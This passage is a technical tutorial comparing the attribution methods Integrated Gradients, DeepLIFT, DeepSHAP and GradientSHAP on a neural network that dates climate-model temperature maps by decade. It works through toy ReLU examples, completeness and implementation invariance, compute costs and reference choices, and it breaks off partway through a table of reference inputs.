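# Comparing Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP variants on a small climate classifier, and choosing among them

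## The decade classifier and the question attribution answers

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a neural network. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a grid point in a temperature map, a positive or negative score for how much it contributed to the output. People who build networks use these scores to check that a prediction rests on sensible evidence, and scientists also use them to look for new patterns in their data.

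Four widely used methods are Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a reference input, such as a blank image, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the parts of the input. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP average such comparisons over several reference inputs to approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a payoff among players. The four methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and in most applications nobody knows the correct scores, so it is hard to choose among them. Having little data makes the choice harder. A small network from climate science is a good example to work through.

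### A network that dates temperature maps

In 2021 the climate scientists Zachary Labe and Elizabeth Barnes trained a network to take a world map of one year's average air temperature and estimate when it dates from. They already knew the dates, but a network can only date a map if it has picked up a temperature pattern that changes over the decades. An explanation of its predictions may show where on the globe that pattern lies. Labe and Barnes found that the key regions were the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia.

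In *Finding the right XAI method* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the task as the decade classifier to compare explanation methods. Its maps come from a climate model, CESM1, which simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times, using a high-emissions scenario for the future. The forty runs, or ensemble members, have the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences. They differ only in the starting state of the atmosphere, which is enough to give each member its own weather. Each member provides 161 annual maps, for a total of 6,440, and each map is a grid of 144 longitudes by 95 latitudes.

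Before training, Bommer and colleagues standardised the temperatures at each grid point by subtracting that point's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the training maps. A value of 0 therefore means that the temperature at a point equals its average over the whole simulated period, and −1 means it is one standard deviation colder. The average includes both the 1920s and the 2070s, so it doesn't describe any particular decade.

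Bommer and colleagues trained two kinds of network. The fully connected network takes the map as a plain list of numbers, with no information about which grid points are neighbours. The convolutional network keeps the grid and slides a window of 6 by 6 points across it in steps of two. It then keeps the largest response in each 2-by-2 block and passes the result to a dense layer. Both networks output 20 probabilities, one for each decade between 1900 and 2100, although the simulations include years from only 17 of those decades. To estimate the year, Bommer and colleagues multiply each decade's central year by its probability and add the results. If the network gives 0.7 to the 2060s and 0.3 to the 2070s, for example, the estimate is 0.7 × 2065 + 0.3 × 2075 = 2068.

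Bommer and colleagues set aside eight whole members (1,288 maps) for testing and used the other 32 for training and validation. Splitting by member keeps neighboring years of the same run, whose weather and ocean temperatures may be similar, from being divided between the training and test sets. Across 50 trained networks of each kind, the fully connected version put 67 ± 4% of test maps in the right decade and the convolutional version 71 ± 2%. Random guessing among the 17 decades would get about 6%. The root-mean-square error in the estimated year was 5.1 years for the fully connected network and 4.5 for the convolutional one, which suggests that many of the misses fall in a neighboring decade. Bommer and colleagues wanted the two accuracies to be close, so that any difference in how well a method explains the two networks would not simply reflect one network being more accurate.

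### Why 6,440 maps are few

Six thousand maps is a small data set for this classifier. Each map holds 13,680 temperatures, more than twice the number of maps, and only about 4,100 of the maps are used to fit the weights. Labe and Barnes's original network had just two hidden layers of 20 units, but its first layer alone contained more than 270,000 weights. With so many more weights than examples, quite different settings of the weights can fit the training maps about equally well, so two networks can predict the same decade from different evidence.

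By contrast, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network on 450,000 artificial images of 4,225 pixels each, or over a hundred images per pixel. They called this sample size unrealistically high, and nobody working with climate maps has that much data. They chose it so that the network would learn its task almost perfectly and errors in the explanations would come mostly from the explanation methods.

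The maps are also less independent than their number suggests, because all forty maps for 2068 contain the same response to the same greenhouse gases and differ only in their weather. More members would help a network distinguish the warming pattern from the weather, but they would all contain the same pattern. For the same reason, the eight test members show how well the network classifies maps with new weather, but not how well it would classify maps from another climate model or emissions scenario.

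Observations are scarcer still. Bommer and colleagues also ran their networks on the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a reconstruction of the weather that actually occurred. It supplies one map per year, and researchers cannot produce more ensemble members because the century happened only once.

### Sensitivity and attribution

All the methods compared here are post-hoc and local, as Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) define those terms in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*. A post-hoc method works on a network that is already trained. A local method explains the prediction for one input, here one year's map, so it addresses questions such as "Why did this network assign this map to the 2060s?" A global method describes the network's behaviour across many inputs.

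It is also an ambiguous one. Somebody who asks it may want to know how the output would respond if a temperature changed a little. That is the network's sensitivity, and the gradient measures it: for each input, the slope of the output with respect to that input, with all the others held fixed. Or they may want to know how much the temperature as it stands has contributed to the output. That is attribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with an example about money. Suppose two investments grow over ten years into a total capital of

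C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂,

and an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should clearly go into the second investment. Yet of the final $115,000, the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. The ranking reverses, and neither ranking is a mistake.

The contributions in this example come from multiplying each input by its slope. This is called input times gradient, and it is the simplest attribution method. It is exact for a linear model, but for a network it treats the slope at the actual input as constant all the way from zero. Its implicit reference input is therefore all zeros, which for standardised temperatures is the map of averages.

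The signs of attributions cause more confusion than their rankings. Hui and colleagues take the function f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), where f equals 2. The gradient is (1, −1). Input times gradient gives (1, 1), and so do Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and GradientSHAP with references that average to zero. The second input has a negative slope and a negative value, so its contribution is positive. In the decade classifier, an unusually cold grid point in the North Atlantic can likewise have a positive attribution for the 2060s because cold there raises the score for that decade. More warmth there would make the 2060s less likely, even though the attribution is positive.

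Hui and colleagues conclude from their example that the attribution is useless as a guide to influencing the outcome, because moving the input in the direction (1, 1) does not change f. They would prefer an explanation that identifies a coordinated pattern that reproduces the prediction on its own. This seems right for their application, where a scientist wants to know how to nudge the ocean towards an El Niño. The coordinate-by-coordinate attribution is still correct for somebody asking which regions contributed to a map's predicted date, since each input did add 1 to the output, but it would be a mistake to use it to plan an intervention.

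In practice, the two quantities can be almost uncorrelated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-equation model of chaotic weather, and compared the scores of several methods at 500 points. The correlation between the gradient and methods of the input-times-gradient type was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.02. When they compared only magnitudes, ignoring signs, it rose to at most 0.35. Lorenz-63 has only three variables, far fewer than the 13,680 here, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gradient map approximates an attribution map.

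Input times gradient always gives an input of exactly zero an attribution of zero, however steep the slope. Mamalakis and colleagues count this as a weakness, since the method ignores whatever effect the zero may have. Higgs and colleagues point out that when zero stands for the average, a variable near its average rightly gets little credit for moving the prediction away from the average prediction. In the decade classifier, many grid points on a map from the middle of the simulated period will be near zero, and being near the long-term average is good evidence for a middle decade. Input times gradient will leave those points almost blank. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the scientist meant to compare the map with the average map.

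Published comparisons nearly always also include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above. The LRP-z variant counts positive and negative contributions alike. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, LRP-z gives the same result as input times gradient.

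### Two answers for 2068

To show why a choice of method is needed, Bommer and colleagues use both DeepSHAP and LRP-z to explain the fully connected network's prediction for the simulated map of the year 2068. They focus on the North Atlantic between 10 and 80°W and 20 and 60°N, which contains a patch that cools while most of the world warms. This patch is a recognised feature of climate change, and the earlier work had found it important for the network's predictions. The two methods agree in some places, such as Australia and around the Antarctic, but give opposite signs in parts of the North Atlantic.

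A disagreement about sign is more serious than one about size. Where the signs are opposite, a climate scientist who used DeepSHAP and one who used LRP-z would contradict each other, one concluding that the temperature at a grid point helped the network towards its answer and the other that it counted against it. The published maps could hardly show a disagreement about size, because Bommer and colleagues rescale each map to run from −1 to 1, which preserves signs but not magnitudes. Labe and Barnes's results cannot resolve the disagreement about sign, because the variant of LRP they used keeps only positive contributions.

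How can two reasonable methods differ on a sign? A toy network with a single input and two ReLU units is enough to produce the effect. Let x be one standardised temperature and let the network's score for some decade be

f(x) = max(0, x + 3) − 3 · max(0, x + 1).

At the average temperature, x = 0, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. In a very cold year, x = −2, the second unit switches off and the score is 1 − 0 = 1, so the cold has raised the score by 1. DeepSHAP's attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the reference, a property called completeness. With zero as the reference and only one input, that input's attribution must be +1. Input times gradient multiplies the input by the slope at x = −2, which is +1, and gives −2 × 1 = −2. LRP-z also gives −2.

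Both numbers reflect true facts. This year's cold raised the score compared with an average year, but slightly less cold would raise it further. The −2 reflects only the second fact, so it is the wrong answer if the question is how much the cold contributed relative to an average year.

The difference comes from the units' biases, the constants 3 and 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference gives the same attributions as the ε-rule of LRP (LRP-z with a tiny stabilising term added). DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and Bommer and colleagues used all-zero reference maps for it, so biases are a plausible source of the disagreement between DeepSHAP and LRP-z over the North Atlantic. Bommer and colleagues attribute the disagreement more generally to how the methods are constructed. DeepSHAP is based on removing features and on a modified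 gradient, while LRP-z is equivalent to input times gradient. They suggest that the two maps may show different aspects of the network's decision.

*Quantus x Climate*, a tutorial on a software package for testing explanations, uses a convolutional network instead of a fully connected one for the same task. It compares five methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, around the same cooling patch. It warns that their explanations may also disagree, and that a scientist who relies on one of them could draw a misleading conclusion about the climate.

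## How the four methods compute an attribution

All four methods take the difference in output between an input x and a reference input x′, f(x) − f(x′), and divide it among the features of x. In the decade classifier, x is one year's map and f is the network's logit for one decade, the raw score before conversion to a probability. The methods can disagree because the effect of one temperature often depends on the others, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide a joint effect.

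A network with two inputs and a single ReLU unit is enough to show this. Call it example A:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

In this example, the input is (2, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). The inputs might be standardised temperatures at two grid points, both warmer than average, and the unit responds only to the part of their combined warmth above 1. The output is 0 for the reference and 2 for the input, so the attributions should add up to 2. Both slopes at (2, 1) are 1, so input times gradient gives attributions of (2, 1). These add up to 3 instead of 2 because the method counts all the warmth, including the part that had no effect on the output.

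### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted a method that still works where small changes in the input don't change a network's output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that uses only this gradient gives x an attribution of 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

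Integrated Gradients uses the slopes all the way from the reference to the input. It draws a straight line between the two, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the way from reference to input. With an all-zero reference, each point on the line is a map with every departure from the long-term average scaled by α. In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so x's attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In example A, the line consists of the points (2α, α), where the inputs add up to 3α. The unit switches on at α = 1/3, so both slopes average 2/3 and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3).

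These add up to 2, so they satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients attributions always do. When α rises by a tiny amount, each feature moves a little, and the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′), and adding up each feature's share gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to this difference. This still holds with the corners in ReLU functions, because the network has a well-defined slope almost everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions match those for smooth approximations of the same networks.

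Software cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

Integrated Gradients approximates its integral with a Riemann sum. With one step and a zero reference, this is input times gradient. In example A, the attributions add up to 3 with one step, 2.4 with five, 2.1 with 20 and 2.01 with 200. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), and taking more steps if they don't. The check is worth doing every time, but it tests only the total, so it can miss errors of opposite sign that cancel across grid points.

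Paths other than the straight line also satisfy completeness. In example A, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 and then x₂ from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1), while the opposite order gives (2, 0). Both add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry, which requires that two features get equal attributions if they are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the reference. They also claimed that no other path guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements. One of these singles out Integrated Gradients by completeness, linearity, zero credit for unused features, and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity. The straight line is therefore a well-supported convention, but a user who does not care about those properties has no reason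 to accept it.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT produces a similar result without moving along a line. The method, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), first runs the reference input through the network and records the activation of every unit. It then runs the actual input and subtracts each unit's reference activation to get a difference, written Δ. A backward pass distributes the output's difference among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs.

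The backward pass works with multipliers. The multiplier from a unit x to a later unit t is the contribution of x to the change in t, divided by the change in x:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

A DeepLIFT multiplier resembles a slope measured over a finite distance. Multipliers combine as slopes do in ordinary backpropagation. To get the multiplier from an input x to the output t through a hidden layer, DeepLIFT multiplies m(x→h) by m(h→t) for each hidden unit h and adds up the products. Each input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

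Two rules give the individual multipliers. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a nonlinear function of one number, such as a ReLU with input z and output y, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δz. When Δz is close to zero, it uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. In example A, the quantity inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 2. The multiplier is therefore 2/3 and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3), the same as for Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues proved that the whole procedure equals ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by Δy/Δz, which makes it easy to program.

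Working with differences also prevents some sudden jumps in attribution. For example, a ReLU might switch on only when x exceeds 10, with a reference of 0. As x passes 10, its input-times-gradient score jumps from 0 to just over 10, while its DeepLIFT attribution rises continuously from 0.

The Rescale rule has a weakness where inputs cancel each other. Suppose the score for a decade equals the smaller of two pieces of evidence, min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) with a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to x₁, and so does Integrated Gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because the score would be 0 without x₂ too. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive changes entering a unit, Δz⁺, from the negative ones, Δz⁻. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once before and once after adding the negative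 part, and averages:

Δy⁺ = ½[g(z′ + Δz⁺) − g(z′)] + ½[g(z′ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z′ + Δz⁻)],

where g is the unit's nonlinear function and z′ its reference input. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts. For the minimum, this gives 1/2 to each input.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The equal split seems better for showing which regions supported a date, since the score requires both, while x₁ alone is the natural answer for showing which region held the score down.

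RevealCancel can also assign credit when a unit's output doesn't change. Take a ReLU with a bias of −1 whose inputs push it up by 5 and down by 6. It is off for both the reference and the input. The Rescale rule gives everything zero, while RevealCancel gives +2 to the upward push and −2 to the downward one. Zero is preferable if the unit is only receiving noise, as Shrikumar and colleagues suspected for some units in their DNA networks. On simulated DNA, they got less noisy results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. Many users have no choice, because the popular software library Captum supports only the Rescale rule, according to its *Algorithm Descriptions*.

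Under either rule, DeepLIFT satisfies completeness exactly, without summing over steps, as long as the network never multiplies two units together. Ancona and colleagues give max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂) as a counterexample. At (3, 1) with a zero reference, the output is 2, but DeepLIFT with ordinary slopes for the product attributes 2 to each input, for a total of 4. Recurrent networks with gates contain such products, but the decade classifier's fully connected and convolutional layers don't.

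### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP aims at a different target, the Shapley value. Imagine the features joining one by one, where joining means changing from the reference value to the actual value. Each feature gets the change in output at the moment it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

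Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have been added. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In Example A, the inputs can join in two orders, which correspond to the two cornered paths from (0, 0) to (2, 1) tried above. If x₁ joins first, the contributions are (1, 1), and if x₂ joins first, they are (2, 0). The Shapley values are the averages, (3/2, 1/2). They give x₁ more than the (4/3, 2/3) from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because x₁ can switch the unit on alone, while x₂ can't. The straight line doesn't capture this difference because both inputs grow together along it.

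Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the attributions add up correctly, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases or leaves unchanged that feature's contribution to every set of other features. The theorem treats each feature as either present or absent, whereas Integrated Gradients uses the values in between. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Shapley values only for someone who accepts that presence is all-or-nothing. That assumption is not obviously right for a temperature, which can be half a degree or two degrees above average.

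Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical, because it requires the network's output for every set of features, and with 13,680 grid points the number of sets has more than 4,100 digits. Sampling random orders in which to add the features reduces the computation, but each order still takes 13,680 evaluations of the network. Many of the evaluated maps would combine 2068 temperatures at some points with average temperatures at neighbouring points. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that such maps, which are unlike anything in the training data, could produce artefacts.

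Lundberg and Lee account for absent features by defining SHAP values through the network's expected output given only the features that are present. Computing that expectation requires a model of how temperatures vary together, so they simplify by assuming first that the features are independent, and then that the network is linear. Temperatures at neighbouring grid points are plainly not independent, and a network with ReLUs is not linear over the whole distance from reference to input.

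DeepSHAP accepts these simplifications in return for speed. It passes DeepLIFT-style multipliers backwards, computing Shapley values only for the small pieces of the network, where they are cheap. The original version took the average input as its single reference, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recounts. Later versions use a background set of R reference inputs and average:

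DeepSHAPᵢ(x) = (1/R) · Σᵣ DeepLIFTᵢ(x, x′ʳ), for r = 1, …, R.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) justifies averaging attributions over a background set on the grounds that Shapley values for the set are averages of the values for single references. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background set.

Suppose the background set in example A contains both (0, 0) and (1, 0). The unit stays on from (1, 0) to (2, 1), so the attributions for that reference are (1, 1). Averaging these with (4/3, 2/3), the attributions for (0, 0), gives (7/6, 5/6). The original version would use the average reference (1/2, 0) and get (6/5, 4/5), so the two versions can differ even on the same background set. If every reference in the set is the same map, DeepSHAP reduces to DeepLIFT.

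Using more references does not make DeepSHAP equal the exact Shapley value. For these two references, the exact values average (5/4, 3/4). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators, meaning that extra computation does not remove their error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. That claim is wrong as stated, because Example A meets these conditions and DeepSHAP gives (4/3, 2/3) there instead of the exact (3/2, 1/2).

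How a method handles maxima matters for the convolutional version of the decade classifier, which keeps the largest response in each block of four. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how best to pass contributions through a maximum. Lundberg and Lee compute the Shapley values for it. To test whether the result matches intuition, they asked 52 people how to split $5 won by three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The prize was a dollar for each correct answer by the best of the three. Shapley values divide the money as $3, $2 and $0. Integrated Gradients from a zero reference would give the first man all $5, since his score is the highest at every point on the line from the reference to the input. The participants' answers were much closer to the Shapley division than to those of the other methods Lundberg and Lee tried. This is some evidence about how people share credit, but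 not about how to attribute a climate network's output.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP also uses a background set, but it averages gradients, as Integrated Gradients does. Computing a separate integral for every reference would be slow, so it samples. In outline, following Captum's description, each draw has four steps:

1. Add a little random (Gaussian) noise to the input, giving x̃.
2. Pick a reference x′ at random from the background set.
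3. Pick a random point on the line between them, x′ + α(x̃ − x′), with α between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the gradient there and multiply it, feature by feature, by x̃ − x′.

The attribution is the average over n draws. Without the noise, it estimates the quantity that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call expected gradients:

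EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where E stands for the average over random references and random α. This is the average of Integrated Gradients over the background set. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) puts the family relationship neatly: expected gradients extends Integrated Gradients in the way that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT.

Despite its name, GradientSHAP does not generally converge to the Shapley values defined above. According to Captum, it approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the reference. In example A with the single reference (0, 0), GradientSHAP converges to the Integrated Gradients result, (4/3, 2/3), as the number of draws grows, rather than to the Shapley values, (3/2, 1/2).

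With few draws, the estimate may not be close to either Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value. One noiseless draw in example A gives (2, 1) if α is above 1/3 and (0, 0) if it is below. The attribution of x₁ is therefore 2 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 2 × √(2/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.94. Averaging n draws divides this by √n, giving a standard error of about 0.42 with five draws and 0.07 with 200. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value differ by only 0.17 on x₁, so five draws are too few to distinguish them. With five draws, about one run in five would give x₁ an attribution of 0.8 or less. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws for their published image maps.

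Sampling error also affects completeness. Each draw in example A adds up to 3 or 0, so an average of five draws can be 1.8 or 2.4 but never the correct total of 2, which is reached only on average. Adding noise changes that average, because the lines now end at noisy copies of the map. The attributions then add up, on average, to the mean output for the noisy copies minus the mean output for the references. The change is slight if the noise is small and the network is smooth nearby, but the user still has to report the noise level.

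### Two networks that compute the same function

Completeness alone does not settle how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues add a further requirement, implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input should also get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring. Example B, which comes from their paper, consists of two such networks:

Network 1: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

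Network 2: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the inner ReLU. This changes the intermediate result only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output 0.

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the outputs are 1 and 0. On the straight line from the reference to the input, the output is max(0, 2α − 1), so it starts to rise at α = 1/2. The average slopes along this line are 1/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂, which Integrated Gradients multiplies by the changes in input, 3 and 1, to get (1.5, −0.5). The result is the same for both networks because the method uses only the gradients of the function they both compute.

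DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule computes attributions that depend on the network's internal structure. In network 1, both inner ReLUs have a multiplier of 1. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2 and the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In network 2, the input to the inner ReLU for x₁ goes from −1 to 2 while its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1 and the attributions are (3 × 2/3, −1) = (2, −1). The negative attribution is twice as large in network 2, even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Both pairs of attributions add up to 1, so a completeness check would not catch the problem.

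RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, which is also the Shapley value here. The rule performs the full Shapley calculation when one input pushes the outer unit up and the other pushes it down. It can't do this when several inputs push the same way, so in example A it returns the same (4/3, 2/3) as Rescale.

When DeepSHAP uses the Rescale rule, it inherits DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance. GradientSHAP uses only gradients, so the quantity it estimates is implementation invariant, although two runs with different random draws will still differ. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but example B contradicts this. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the original conclusion that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance.

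This can matter for real networks, even though they almost never compute identical functions. Some rearrangements, such as doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, don't change DeepLIFT's attributions. But the attributions can differ when networks place their thresholds in different layers, as in example B. A climate scientist who trains the decade classifier several times will see the attribution maps vary. If two networks' Integrated Gradients maps differ for the same year and reference, and both were computed with enough steps, the networks must compute different functions, whereas a difference between their DeepLIFT maps might only reflect how each network arranges the same computation.

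### When the methods agree

For a linear model, every method gives each feature the same attribution, wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), which is the weight times the difference from the reference, although GradientSHAP adds some sampling error. With a background set, the average reference value replaces xᵢ′. The methods agree because the effect of each feature does not depend on the others.

Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule also give the same attributions for any single unit that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. As the input moves along the straight line, the weighted sum moves steadily from z′ to z. Integrated Gradients therefore uses the function's average slope between z′ and z, which is the change in output divided by the change in z. That ratio is the Rescale multiplier, so both methods gave (4/3, 2/3) in example A, where the Shapley values were different.

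The result also holds for a network with one hidden layer if f is its logit, because the logit is then a weighted sum of single units and both methods handle a weighted sum by adding up its parts. The agreement no longer holds with a second hidden layer. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, proved that the Rescale rule equals Integrated Gradients applied separately to each layer, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) contains a later proof. In effect, DeepLIFT uses a new straight line at every layer, from that layer's reference activations to its actual ones, whereas Integrated Gradients uses one straight line through the input space and whatever path this produces in the activations of later layers.

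Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT disagree on network 2 of Example B. As the input moves steadily from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the first inner ReLU stays at 0 until α reaches 1/3, while the second rises from the start. The path through the hidden layer therefore bends, and the outer ReLU is off for the first half. DeepLIFT replaces the bent path with a straight one, on which the outer ReLU is on throughout. In network 1, neither inner ReLU switches along the way, so the hidden path is straight and the two methods agree.

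A shallow network has few layers in which such bends can arise and build up, so the two methods should give similar results. Ancona and colleagues found that the results of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated very highly across several image and text networks, especially on simple models, except in a recurrent network with multiplying gates. The methods also give similar results when the input is near the reference, because both then reduce to the gradient times a small difference. Labe and Barnes's original network had two hidden layers, so close agreement is likely there but not guaranteed, especially since a map from the 2070s is far from the average map.

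### What each method costs

The table lists the compute each method needs to attribute one decade's logit for one map, measured in units of one forward and one backward pass through the network. It also lists the properties worked out above.

| Method | Completeness | Implementation invariance | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, up to the error of the Riemann sum | Yes | m steps, usually 20 to 300 |
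| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Exact, if no units multiply each other | No | 1, plus a forward pass for the reference |
| DeepSHAP (Rescale) | Exact under the same condition, relative to the average output for the background set | No | About R, one per reference |
| GradientSHAP | Only on average, and noise shifts the total | Yes, apart from sampling error | n, one per draw |
| Exact Shapley values | Exact | Yes | 2ᵈ forward passes for d features |

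The differences in compute grow with the size of the background set. Averaging Integrated Gradients over 100 reference maps with 50 steps each takes 5,000 passes, while DeepSHAP takes about 100. The user chooses the number of passes for GradientSHAP, and using too few makes the map noisy.

On large data sets, computing time can determine the choice of method. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining predictions for 137,778 hospital patients with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly masked inputs, would take 300 hours. But a forward pass through a decade classifier the size of Labe and Barnes's takes roughly 270,000 multiplications, so even 5,000 passes for each of the 1,288 test maps should take minutes on an ordinary computer. Speed is therefore little reason to choose DeepLIFT or to stop GradientSHAP after five draws.

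## Fixing the reference input and the other settings

All four methods need a reference input because they explain the difference between the model's output for that reference and its output for the input of interest. Software often supplies a default reference, and the user may not notice. Yet changing the reference can alter an attribution map more than changing the method does.

The choice of reference input changes the attributions even in a linear model. Suppose the logit for the 2060s rises by 2 for every standard deviation of warmth at some grid point. In 2068 the point is 0.1 standard deviations above its long-term average, and between 1920 and 1949 it averaged 1.2 below. Its attribution is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 relative to the long-term average and 2 × (0.1 + 1.2) = 2.6 relative to the early decades. Both numbers are correct, though the point appears unimportant with the first reference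 and very important with the second.

### What the reference stands for

The maps are standardised, so an all-zero reference in the decade classifier is the average climate of 1920 to 2080. The attributions show which departures from that average raised or lowered a decade's score. If the reference is the mean map of 1920–1949, they show which changes since then affected the score. If it is a background set drawn from all years, they show how this map differs from typical ones, averaged over many comparisons.

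In a linear network, only the average of the background set affects the result, so a large random sample of the training maps would give nearly the same result as the all-zero map, but in a nonlinear network the two can differ. A background set also has the advantage that each reference is a year the climate model produced. No single year looks like the all-zero map, because averaging thousands of maps has removed the weather.

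Higgs and colleagues warn that such a mean state can be a problem for a network trained on realistic states. They add that even between two realistic maps, the straight line used by Integrated Gradients may pass through maps with no physical meaning. So real references reduce the problem but don't remove it. They report that nobody has yet measured how much the problem distorts attributions in realistic Earth system models.

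### One prediction, four references

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, tested the effect of the reference on a task much like the decade classifier's. They used annual temperature maps for 1850 to 2100, each with 10,512 grid points, from 80 runs of a newer climate model, CESM2. Their network reads one map from one run and estimates that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. To do this well, it has to detect the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences and ignore that run's weather.

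The network has two hidden layers, with eight and five ReLU units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was about 0.07 °C. They then explained one prediction, for the 2022 map of the 80th run, using Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. The network's estimate was 15.4 °C, almost exactly right. They repeated the explanation with four references, the last three also from the 80th run:

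| Reference | Output for the reference | Required sum of attributions | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
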